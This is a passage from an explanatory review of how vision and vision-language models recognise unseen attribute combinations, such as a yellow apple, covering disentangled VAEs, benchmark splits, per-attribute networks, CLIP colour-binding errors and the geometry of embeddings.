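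Using generated images to supply the missing combinations may be circular, because the generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier. If every apple in them is red, the generator may only be able to produce red apples. Sauer and Geiger observed this problem with a standard variational autoencoder (VAE), which could not generate green zeros when all the zeros in training were red.

Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) put the objection in causal terms in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*. If a hidden confounder affects both the attribute we want to set and something else in the picture, the training images generally do not determine what an intervention would produce.

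The test used the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influenced both digit and background. In the training images, 61% of the zeros had a blue background. Setting the digit to zero regardless of the hidden variable would have made that share 40%. A VAE, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model gave blue backgrounds to 61%, 61% and 58% of their zeros, so all three copied the bias.

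Without further assumptions, the training data show only that between 28% and 82% of images would have a blue background if every image showed a zero. The lower limit is the share of all images that show a zero on blue. The upper limit adds every image of a one, because any of them might have had a blue background as a zero.

The same calculation works for Set A. If somebody sprayed all the fruit yellow, between 0% and 50% of it would be apples, because no image shows a yellow apple and half the fruit is red. The share would be 50% if every apple stayed an apple, and 0% if the spray turned them all into bananas. The photographs are consistent with both possibilities, and we can rule out the second only because we know what paint does.

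However, this result concerns how often attributes occur together, so it doesn't settle the objection. In Chen and colleagues' data every digit appeared on both backgrounds, so the generators could produce a zero on green but produced too few of them. With labels for both attributes, we could correct that by requesting each combination equally often. This might work for Set C, if ten photographs are enough to learn what a yellow apple looks like. The problem is worse for Set A, because the generator has no example of the missing combination to learn from.

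Unlabelled properties can also cause problems. If the banana stall has warmer lighting than the apple stall, a generator that learns "yellow" from bananas may produce yellow apples in warm light.

A few well-chosen extra images can enable a model to generate the missing combinations. Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, trained a VAE on 60,000 digits in which each digit had its own colour. They then added versions of 600 images with only the shape or only the colour changed. These came from one row and one column of the ten-by-ten grid of shapes and colours, giving 19 combinations, the minimum that the path rule requires to connect ten shapes with ten colours. The VAE could then draw every digit in every colour, including at least 71 combinations absent from its training images.

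Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, built a generator to produce unseen combinations of properties. It trains on one group of ordinary images and one group for each property that somebody has changed. An added layer has separate weights for each group, and combining the weights for two changed properties changes both at once. Set A has no suitable groups, but Set B could provide them. Starting from green bananas, changing the type gives green apples and changing the colour gives yellow bananas, so both changes together should give yellow apples.

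Markham and colleagues measured the distance between generated images and real images of the unseen combinations, with a lower distance being better. On simple coloured shapes, the distance was 0.081 with the added layer and 0.248 for the same network trained on all the groups pooled. On more realistic rendered objects, the difference was much smaller, 0.051 against 0.056. They did not train a classifier on the generated images, so we don't know whether one trained on images of this quality would learn to recognise a yellow apple.

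## Do disentangled models recognise unseen combinations in tests?

Researchers mostly test recognition of unseen combinations on pictures made for the purpose, because they need to know the value of every factor in every image. Three especially common datasets are dSprites (flat black-and-white shapes), Shapes3D (computer-rendered solids in a coloured room) and MPI3D (photographs of small objects on a robot arm). Each contains every combination of its factors. Shapes3D, for example, combines 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles and 10 colours each for the object, the floor and the wall, which makes 480,000 images.

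A test has three steps:

1. Choose some combinations and remove every image of them from the training set.
2. Train the network on the rest.
3. Measure its accuracy on the removed images, and compare it with the accuracy on new images of seen combinations.

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) used a split of Shapes3D close to the fruit example. The pill shape never appears in blue, purple or any other colour from the second half of the spectrum, though other shapes do, and pills appear in red and orange. The fruit equivalent is Set B plus red bananas, so that bananas come in all three colours and only the yellow apple is missing.

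This is easier than Set A or Set B. If the energies are additive, then by the path rule the training images determine what a yellow apple looks like. A network that still fails may have had enough information but not used it.

### Early hopes and the first negative results

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) proposed that a model that has learned the factors underlying its data should be able to recombine familiar values of those factors. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained without certain handwritten digits, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, could still reconstruct them.

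*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) compares an easy test with a hard one. In the easy test, the training images lack a single combination of all the factors, such as small yellow apples on the left of the picture, but still include large yellow apples, and small ones on the right. In the hard test, the training images include no yellow apples at all. VAEs with highly disentangled codes passed the easy test but failed the hard one, and those with higher disentanglement scores did no better. Earlier successes may therefore have come from easy tests, which a network can pass by interpolating between similar images.

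Montero and colleagues got the same outcome when they supplied perfectly disentangled codes instead of learned ones. A VAE's generator produces images from these codes, so it must have failed to produce the new combinations. This result is less relevant to recognising fruit because a classifier doesn't have to produce images.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested recognition directly by training classifiers to predict an object's shape and size from a VAE's code. The table shows how often the classifiers got both right using codes from β-VAE, a widely used type of VAE whose training more strongly encourages the numbers in the code to be independent.

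| Dataset | Test images chosen at random | Unseen combinations | Unseen combinations, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 99.9% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D | 91.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

On dSprites, accuracy on shape alone was also 0%, although guessing among three shapes would give 33%. So the classifier consistently gave the wrong shape for the new combinations, much as a classifier trained on Set A calls yellow apples bananas.

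### Where the code goes wrong

When a VAE fails on a yellow apple, either the encoder has given it the wrong code or the generator has drawn the wrong picture from the right code. Only the encoder's error would matter for recognition, and that is the error Montero and colleagues found in 2022.

One task pushes a network to separate the factors. The network gets two images and the name of a factor, and has to output the first image with that factor taken from the second. Given a red apple, a green banana and the word "colour", it should output a green apple. Many of the networks trained on this task were highly disentangled, scoring above 0.95 out of 1.

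On unseen combinations, these networks usually got the colour right and the shape wrong, for example turning a blue pill into a blue sphere. The error came at least partly from the encoder, because its shape code for the blue pill had shifted towards the codes of shapes that appeared in blue during training. The researchers then removed the generator and trained encoders to predict the true factor values directly, and the codes for unseen combinations shifted in the same way. Tonnaer observed similar errors in a doctoral thesis, where a VAE rebuilt oblong shapes in unseen colours mostly as spheres of the correct colour.

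A code can be disentangled and still do this. For example, suppose that in the fruit version of the split, where only the yellow apple is missing, the network's code for fruit type is +1 if the fruit is round and not yellow, and −1 otherwise.

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | +1 | +1 | **−1** (unseen) |
| Banana | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the five seen combinations this code is perfect. Changing the colour never changes it, so its interventional robustness score (IRS) as a code for fruit type is 1. If we include yellow apples and make all six combinations equally common, the average code for apples is 1/3, and setting the colour to yellow moves it by 4/3. For bananas the movement is 0, so the average over the two types is 2/3. The largest movement from the overall average of −1/3 is 4/3, which gives

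IRS = 1 − (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5

No score computed on the seen combinations could reveal the problem. Training may also lead a network to learn this code, since every yellow fruit in the training data is a banana.

When Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of floor colour and wall colour from training, their networks did encode and reconstruct the unseen combinations correctly. The floor and the wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each colour from its own part of the picture. Shape and colour, however, jointly determine the same pixels, and the researchers call such factors interacting. Fruit type and colour interact in this sense, while a bird and its background mostly do not.

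They also tried two more elaborate VAEs. One had separate codes for discrete factors such as shape, and it failed on shape and position in dSprites. The other, designed to learn how the factors transform an image, succeeded on floor and wall colours but failed on shape and object colour.

A later paper from the same group, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), tested Slot Attention, which divides an image's features among a few "slots", ideally one for each object. Slot Attention succeeded on some of the hard splits where the earlier models had failed, though it still had trouble with shapes in new rotations.

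### Beyond autoencoders

Schott and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem was specific to VAEs. They trained over 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on photographs. Each model had to predict the value of every factor, and their score was

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the factor)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average value scores 0. Scores generally fell on unseen combinations, although many models did well on Shapes3D. They fell most on MPI3D, the most realistic of the datasets. Adding a classifier to a disentangled VAE gave worse results than training a supervised network directly.

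These results provide little evidence about shape and colour, because the researchers never withheld combinations that involved shape. Their splits needed factors with a natural order, such as size.

When one factor took a value outside the training range, the models usually got that factor wrong but predicted the others almost as well as before, though less consistently. A network that has never seen blue might therefore still recognise a blue apple as an apple.

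### Testing separation strictly

Camposampiero and colleagues ran the largest study so far, training more than 5,000 networks. They argue that earlier results are hard to compare because the tests differed in their index c, the number of attribute values that a test image is guaranteed to share with its nearest training image.

A third attribute, size, shows why this matters. Suppose the test image is a small yellow apple.

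| | What training lacks | What training may include |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | small yellow apples | large yellow apples, small red apples, small yellow bananas |
| c = 1 | all yellow apples, all small apples and all small yellow fruit | large red apples, large yellow bananas, small red bananas |

With c = 2, a network can pass without separating type from colour. It could learn "yellow apple" as a single unit from large yellow apples and combine that with "small". With c = 1, no two of the test image's values occurred together in training, so the network can't have learned any pair of them as a unit and has to learn each value separately.

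Building a split with c = 1 involves marking the last few values of each attribute and removing every image with two or more marked values. In Shapes3D, one of the four shapes and three of the ten object colours are marked, so that shape never appears in those three colours during training but does appear in the other seven. About 60% of the images remain for training. This split tests all pairs of attributes with one training run, whereas the earlier approach of withholding one pair at a time needs a new network for each pair.

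Accuracy on unseen combinations depended heavily on the index c. On dSprites, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of new images of seen combinations. On unseen combinations, it classified 97.9% correctly with c = 3, 86.7% with c = 2 and only 21.4% with c = 1. Researchers who tested only c = 2 or 3 could easily have concluded that ordinary networks handle new combinations well. Accuracy did not always rise with c, though. On MPI3D, it was 95.0% with c = 3 and 65.5% with c = 4, so the choice of values to withhold probably matters too.

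A prediction counts as correct only if every attribute is right, so the scores are lower than they would be for fruit type alone. A network that got each of five attributes right 97% of the time, independently, would score 86%.

### A separate network for each attribute

The simplest way to keep fruit type and colour apart is to train two networks, one with only the type labels and one with only the colour labels. Camposampiero and colleagues call this an explicitly disentangled (ED) architecture. It works with any number of attributes, but each new attribute needs another whole network.

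Their cheaper alternative, the Attribute Invariant Network (AIN), separates only the beginning and the end:

type score = g_type(m(h_type(x)))

colour score = g_colour(m(h_colour(x)))

Here h_type and h_colour are small encoders, m is a large network that both attributes share, and g_type and g_colour are the final classifiers. The image passes through m once for each attribute. In the experiments, each encoder was a single convolutional layer, and the design increased the number of parameters by between 6.4% and 16%.

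The argument for it concerns gradients. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would change the loss. The colour score does not depend on h_type, so

∂(colour loss)/∂(h_type) = 0

A mistake about colour therefore never changes the type encoder. In a standard network, both attributes share one encoder, so mistakes about either one change it.

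The next table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations with c = 1. I-RAVEN contains simple grey shapes from a visual reasoning test, CLEVR contains rendered solids and Cars3D contains rendered cars. The AIN and the separate networks are based on ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Standard ResNet-18 | Best standard network of any kind | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
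| CLEVR | 24.7% | 39.4% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 57.9% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 40.4% | 43.9% | 46.7% |

Separate networks also raised accuracy from 21.4% to 61.3% on dSprites and from 85.5% to 96.1% on Shapes3D, compared with the standard ResNet-18.

The gain on I-RAVEN looks so large partly because ResNet-18 did unusually badly there. A ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, reached 44.9% without any separation. On MPI3D, the best standard network beat the AIN. But fully separate networks beat every standard network on all six datasets. Their larger size doesn't explain this. I-RAVEN has three attributes, so it needs three separate ResNet-18s, and together these have fewer parameters than one ResNet-101, which got only 34.1%.

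The researchers also ran the older kind of test, which withholds one pair of attributes at a time. For shape and size in dSprites, most standard networks had 0% accuracy on unseen combinations, while separate networks averaged 84% over five runs. Shape and size were also difficult in other datasets, so some pairs of attributes seem harder to separate whichever network is used.

### What the gradient argument leaves out

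The gradient argument shows that colour labels cannot affect the type encoder, but the colour of the pixels still can. A separate network trained to recognise fruit type on Set A is the same as the ordinary classifier from the earlier example, which recognises 9.0% of yellow apples.

Separate networks probably did well in these tests because most shapes appeared in most colours, so colour was only weak evidence of shape. A network that predicts only the shape therefore gains little by using colour. A standard network has to represent both, and it may learn features for whole combinations, such as "red cube", because one feature then helps predict both labels. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees complete separation.

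It is more surprising that the AIN works so well, because the colour loss changes the shared network m, which also processes the type features. The zero gradient applies only to the first layer. The AIN still matched fully separate networks on CLEVR, but it performed much worse than them on MPI3D.

### Pretraining and other remedies

Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than the same networks trained from scratch. With c = 1, pretraining lowered ResNet-101's accuracy on all six datasets, for example from 34.1% to 7.7% on I-RAVEN and from 42.5% to 27.7% on MPI3D. On Cars3D, the pretrained network was also much worse on *seen* combinations (67% against 93%), so part of its problem was that it hadn't learned the task well. On I-RAVEN, it had perfect accuracy on seen combinations but still failed on unseen ones.

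Schott and colleagues had found the opposite on MPI3D, where pretraining seemed to help. The two studies used different tasks, image processing and networks, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. ImageNet is also small compared with the datasets used to train more recent pretrained models, and its photographs look very different from grey shapes on a plain background.

Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help either. Accuracy on seen combinations was not a reliable guide to when to stop training. In the tests with one pair at a time, using it to choose the stopping point gave results about 9 points below the best point in the same training run. Reserving one withheld combination for this purpose did no better.

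Separate networks kept their advantage when some training labels were wrong or missing. The researchers gave 10% of the MPI3D training images wrong labels for two attributes, and removed the colour and horizontal position labels from the whole set. With c = 1, separate networks scored 71.1%, the AIN 46.8% and a standard ResNet-50 38.1%.

### Two readings of the evidence

The failures of disentangled VAEs have led some researchers to doubt that disentanglement helps with new combinations. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) summarises two studies of VAEs as finding that more disentangled models did no better on new combinations than less disentangled ones, and sometimes did worse.

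The other reading is that the tested models were disentangled only on the combinations they had seen. For example, the type code that is −1 for every yellow fruit gets a perfect score in training, but it isn't causally disentangled, because painting an apple yellow changes the code.

Several results support the second reading. In 2022, Montero and colleagues examined encoders that separated the factors for seen combinations but shifted the codes of unseen ones. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes VAEs that often scored above 0.99 for disentanglement but seemed to lose it when the distribution of images changed. On such images, higher disentanglement scores were no longer associated with more accurate predictions.

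Schott and colleagues computed their disentanglement score on training and test images together, so it covered the unseen combinations. Higher scores correlated with better predictions (0.63), although the strength of the correlation varied between datasets. When they supplied a code that was perfectly disentangled on the test images, R² was at least 0.99. This is consistent with the failure with perfect codes in 2021, because reading a shape from a code is much easier than drawing it.

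The second reading fits the evidence better, but it is nearly true by definition, because a model whose type code is correct for yellow apples has already recognised them. We need a training method that keeps the factors separate on unseen combinations too, and a high score on the training combinations doesn't show that we have one.

The comparison of architectures is the best evidence that separation itself helps, but it is indirect. Camposampiero and colleagues compared accuracies and did not check whether the representations were disentangled. Their separate networks also differed from the standard ones in details such as the final classifier, though changing the classifier made little difference on most datasets.

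### Building separation into the code

Another approach is to give the network a code in which the attributes have fixed places. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, use tensor product representations, which join each attribute's name to its value. A yellow apple is

O = r_type ⊗ f_apple + r_colour ⊗ f_yellow

The r vectors stand for the attributes and the f vectors for their values. If r_type = (1, 0) and r_colour = (0, 1), then O is a table with f_apple in the first row and f_yellow in the second. Multiplying O by r_type gives f_apple, whatever the colour. TPR-Attention is a network layer that finds objects by their attributes, reads values out in this way, changes them and writes them back.

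The task was again to copy one attribute from a second object to the first. In one test, the training data contained no red squares. A single layer of TPR-Attention had a lower error on red squares than a layer of ordinary attention or a one-layer residual network, averaged over five runs. It also did better when the researchers added to the code a component that mixed shape and colour.

However, the network received the factor values directly and never saw an image. A red square therefore already had the correct code, even though none appeared in training. The failures in 2022 happened one step earlier, when the encoder had to produce the code from pixels. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz name a learned encoder as the next step and cite earlier work that recovered disentangled factors from images. But an encoder that produces correct codes for seen combinations may still produce wrong ones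 for unseen combinations. They also caution that the advantage may not persist in networks with several layers.

None of these studies compared separate networks with a shared one on ordinary photographs after withholding a combination such as yellow apples. MPI3D comes closest because its images are real photographs, but they all show simple objects on the same robot arm. Camposampiero and colleagues leave large photograph collections such as ImageNet to future work, because their factors are noisy and partly unknown. In a photograph of a fruit, ripeness, shadows and the other fruit in the bowl can all affect the colour, and usually nobody has labelled them.

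## Do large pretrained models recognise oddly coloured fruit?

Large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of photographs from the web. These almost certainly include some yellow apples, which are common in shops. The training data is therefore more like Set C, where yellow apples are rare, than Set A, where there are none. Stranger fruit, such as a blue strawberry, may still be missing.

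### Matching images with text

CLIP, the image-and-text model that several earlier methods build on, consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding g(text) of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the embedding of each image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions.

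To classify a fruit, we write a caption for each label and choose the one most similar to the image. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so it labels the image "apple" rather than "banana" if

f(x) · g("a photo of an apple") > f(x) · g("a photo of a banana")

The text embeddings therefore serve as the final classifier, and nobody has to train one on fruit.

Many captions also mention an attribute, so the model sees the word "yellow" with many different objects. But Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. "Melted apple" is one of the pairs that occur rarely or never.

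A model shown a yellow apple can name the wrong fruit because of the colour ("banana") or the wrong colour because of the fruit ("red"). In Set A, the rule 2x_s + 8x_c is best for both labels. It gets the fruit right for only 9.0% of yellow apples, but the colour right for the other 91.0%. So a model that names odd colours well may still fail to recognise the fruit.

### Naming the wrong colour

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, put photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and asked CLIP to choose the colour of one of them from five options. When the picture showed a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP chose purple for the lemon. Over 494 two-object pictures, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. With a single object in the picture, it was right 92.9% of the time.

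They think this happens because CLIP treats the image and the caption as unordered collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already matches the yellow in the picture, because lemons are usually yellow. Adding "purple" also matches the aubergine, so "purple lemon" fits the whole picture better than "yellow lemon". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes such failures to the comparison between image and text, rather than to either embedding on its own.

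The explanation also fits a test on generated images of oddly coloured fruit. If the lemon is red and the aubergine green, neither name suggests either colour. CLIP chose almost at random, with 43.6% of its answers right and 51.7% giving the other object's colour. With a single oddly coloured fruit, it was right about 80% of the time. But the captions for single fruits mentioned only "the object", so that part of the test could not show whether a fruit's name biases the answer towards its usual colour.

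Further training can create that bias. Yamada and colleagues added a layer that processes the image and text together, and trained it on questions about everyday photographs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 1.1% to 35.2%, but on oddly coloured pairs it fell from 43.6% to 21.6%. About 71% of the answers for the oddly coloured pairs were colours that neither fruit had. The layer had probably learned which colours usually go with which fruit.

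Newer multimodal models generate their answers as text instead of comparing captions. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They changed the hue, but not the texture or shading, in pictures of 575 objects with a well-known colour, producing images such as a blue strawberry. They then asked the models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?"

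| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", odd colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", odd colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models named odd colours almost as accurately as usual ones, and most of their mistakes confused similar hues, such as gold and orange. They did much worse when asked what colour a type of fruit usually is. After seeing a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue. So in these tests the picture overrode what the models had learned about strawberries.

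*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured images from the same dataset to study what determines whether a model answers from the picture or from its general knowledge. It analyses only images for which the model answers both kinds of question correctly, so it doesn't measure how often models fail.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports much worse results on a newer benchmark, where most models named odd colours correctly only about 30% of the time. The paper suggests that the models can detect the colours but connect them to the wrong object, or that the unusual colour conflicts with what they have learned. The models tested include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

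Some colour errors are unrelated to an object's usual colour. In an example from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), a model answered that a digit 9 was green. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but changed when they recoloured the background. Visual CounterFact, the dataset of Golovanevsky and colleagues, shows objects on white backgrounds, which may be one reason models score higher on it.

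It can also be unclear which colour name is right. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) fills an outline drawing with a colour in 13 steps, from 0% to 100%, to find the point at which a model starts to call the object that colour. People followed the rules they reported using, but the models did not follow theirs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that putting a few examples in the prompt can help correct wrong answers.

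### Naming the wrong fruit

The questions in *Pixels Versus Priors* name the object, so the models never had to recognise a blue strawberry as a strawberry. The test by Gare and colleagues is closer to our problem. CLIP was much less accurate on oddly coloured fruit in that test, which shows that web-scale training did not solve the problem for CLIP.

ImageNet-AO is a broader test that uses generated pictures of objects with unusual attributes. *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP* (Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version, with about 12,000 combinations, and compared CLIP models with networks trained on ImageNet labels. An answer counted as correct if it named the object. The CLIP models trained on large datasets consistently did better on the unusual combinations, even when the other networks were about as accurate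 on ordinary photographs. The researchers credit the captions used to train CLIP, but the CLIP models had also seen far more images, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, made a larger version as follows:

1. They combined 140 attributes, including colours, materials and textures, with the 1,000 object names in ImageNet, and generated pictures of each combination.
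2. People removed pictures that did not clearly show both the object and the attribute.
3. The researchers searched the captions of several large training sets. They removed a combination if both of its words occurred in the same caption, even if the attribute described something else.
4. They also removed pictures that closely resembled images in those training sets.

This left more than 20,000 combinations. "Yellow apple" would almost certainly have failed the third step, so the dataset tests stranger combinations than ours.

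Each model had to choose the right combination from about 21,000. The best CLIP model was 70.9% accurate, and several of OpenAI's original CLIP models were about 46% accurate. Both figures are far above chance. But an answer is wrong if either the colour or the object is wrong, so we cannot tell how often an odd colour led a model to name the wrong object.

The 2026 benchmark that found low accuracy on odd colours also tested whether models could name objects in contexts where they rarely occur, and the models did poorly there too. This suggests that the first kind of mistake also affects multimodal models, although recognising an object in an unlikely place is a different problem from recognising a fruit in an unlikely colour.

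### More images or more combinations?

More data can mean more photographs of familiar combinations or photographs of new ones. Uselis and colleagues separated the two by training ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures with two attributes, where each attribute has n values and each value occurs in k combinations.

The setting with n = 3 and k = 1 is Set A with a third fruit and a third colour. The researchers increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and for some datasets to 120,000. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on seen ones. The path rule leads us to expect this gap, since no path joins a fruit to any colour except its own.

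With k = 2, training includes six of the nine combinations, and paths join every fruit to every colour. The network still did badly, so the missing information was only part of the problem. Its accuracy at naming digits, for example, was about 78 points lower on unseen combinations of digit and colour.

Accuracy improved when the researchers included a larger share of the combinations. They also tested whether a linear classifier could predict the two attributes from the network's representation after training on examples of every combination.

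| Share of combinations in training | Attributes readable from the representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | less than 80% of the time | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | almost always | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | almost always | over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the representation contains the information, but a classifier that has not seen every combination cannot use all of it. These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to decide when to stop training.

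The CLIP results also suggest that the choice of training data matters, not just the quantity. Abbasi and colleagues compared two versions of the same network trained on CommonPool, a large web collection. The version trained on all the images scored 54.7% on ImageNet-AO, while the one trained only on images that matched their captions well scored 63.6%, despite having about 7 billion fewer images to draw on. In the earlier study by Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues, models did better when the attributes in their training captions were harder to predict from the objects. This comparison is weaker evidence because the training sets also differed in other ways.

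The frequency of individual objects in CLIP's training data also matters. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* finds that this frequency predicts CLIP's accuracy well on images with object combinations that were absent from that data. This is encouraging for oddly coloured fruit, since apples and yellow things are both common.

### Why fruit and colour should be perpendicular

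The networks that did best in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues represented each image approximately as a sum, with one part for each attribute. The same researchers explain why in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider an encoder with fixed embeddings and train linear classifiers on top of it, one for fruit type and one for colour. They then set three requirements:

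- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is a possible embedding that the classifiers would label with it. For example, some region must count as both "apple" and "yellow".
- **Transferability:** after training on any sufficiently informative set of combinations, the classifiers label all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** the predicted probabilities for an image do not depend on which of those sets was used for training.

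With two fruits and two colours, a set is sufficiently informative if it contains any three of the four combinations. Set A has only two. Suppose an encoder gives each fruit the following pair of numbers.

| | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Banana | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

These embeddings form a square. Each is the sum of a fruit part, (1, 0) for apple or (−1, 0) for banana, and a colour part, (0, 1) for red or (0, −1) for yellow. The line from banana to apple is perpendicular to the line from yellow to red.

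If we now train a linear classifier on everything except yellow apples, gradient descent with the usual loss moves it towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The nearest apple and banana are the two red ones, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the boundary is the vertical line where the first number is 0. The yellow apple is on the correct side of this line.

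Next, suppose the colour parts are (1, 1) for red and (−1, −1) for yellow, so making a fruit redder also moves it towards "apple".

| | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Banana | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) |

Every embedding is still the sum of two parts. But the boundary between the red apple and the red banana is now where the first number is 1, which puts the yellow apple on the banana side. The embeddings contain enough information to tell apples from bananas, because the first number minus the second is 1 for both apples and −1 for both bananas. A classifier trained on yellow apples would learn this rule.

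The proof generalises this picture:

1. Stability requires the same fruit boundary whichever combination is missing from training. Both apples and both bananas must then be equally far from it, so changing the colour moves an embedding parallel to the boundary.
2. A maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. Changing an apple into a banana of the same colour therefore moves the embedding at a right angle to the boundary.
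3. The two changes are therefore perpendicular, and the change from apple to banana is the same for both colours. The four embeddings form a rectangle, and each is a fruit part plus a colour part.

Stability is the most debatable requirement. If the colour parts were (0.25, 1) and (−0.25, −1), the classifier would still label all four combinations correctly, whichever one was missing from training. But the boundary would be at 0.25 if yellow apples were missing and at −0.25 if red bananas were, which violates stability. A model can therefore recognise yellow apples even if its parts are only roughly perpendicular. The proof also covers only linear classifiers and attributes with two values.

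### How closely real models match the picture

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* had already found that sums of parts often approximate CLIP-like embeddings of combined concepts well. The later paper by Uselis and colleagues measured this in CLIP, in SigLIP, a similar image-and-text model, and in DINO, which learns from images without captions. They estimated the part for each value by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value, so the part for "apple" would be the average over all apples. They then calculated

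R² = 1 − Σ |embedding − sum of its parts|² / Σ |embedding − average embedding|²

An R² of 1 means the sums reproduce the embeddings exactly. R² was calculated after removing information unrelated to the attributes and rescaling the rest so that a few strong directions could not dominate.

The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that sums of parts explain about half of the variation in the relevant information. The random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in a network with random parameters. The models' representations are therefore much closer to having perpendicular parts than to being exact sums.

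To test whether this structure is associated with better recognition, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. In all three datasets, models with a higher R² were generally more accurate. The same was true on ImageNet-AO with captions as the classifiers. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) similarly found that, among vision models trained on shapes that each appeared in only two colours, those that kept shape and colour more separate were more accurate on unseen pairs.

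These are correlations between models, and better training could improve both the structure and the accuracy. R² alone also would not reveal the failure in the slanted example, where the sums are exact but the classifier still labels the yellow apple a banana.

The 2025 study directly tested how useful this structure is. If each embedding is an exact sum of sufficiently distinct parts, two combinations per value can be enough to recognise all the others, provided that paths connect them. With only two combinations per value, the best pretrained model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset, but no model was perfect. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. A model trained without captions, such as DINOv2, might therefore be better for recognising a yellow apple as an apple.

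### Changing one concept at a time

If a model represents colour separately, changing the colour part of an embedding should not change the fruit type it represents. Abbasi and colleagues tried the first step, changing the colour part, with CLIP. They took two computer-rendered images that differed only in the object's colour, found the numbers in the embedding that mattered most for colour, and swapped them until the embedding matched a caption naming the other colour.

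They report that models with higher accuracy on unusual combinations needed fewer swaps. This is true within each family of models but not between families. OpenAI's largest model in this comparison needed 5 swaps and had 52.3% accuracy, while the largest model trained on LAION data needed 40 and had 64.6%. Because both images showed the same shape, the test also could not determine whether the swapped numbers contained information about shape.

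Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the activations of multimodal models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for the "this" question and the "most" question, then added it while the model was processing a new question. This corrected 90% to 94% of wrong answers, changing them from the usual colour to the visible one. The opposite change, from the visible colour to the usual one, worked for only 46% to 57%. These results show that people can control which source of information determines the colour answer, but not that they can change the represented colour without affecting the represented fruit.

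The clearest test of side effects comes from language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. Most features responded to only one concept, so they scored highly on a standard measure of disentanglement.

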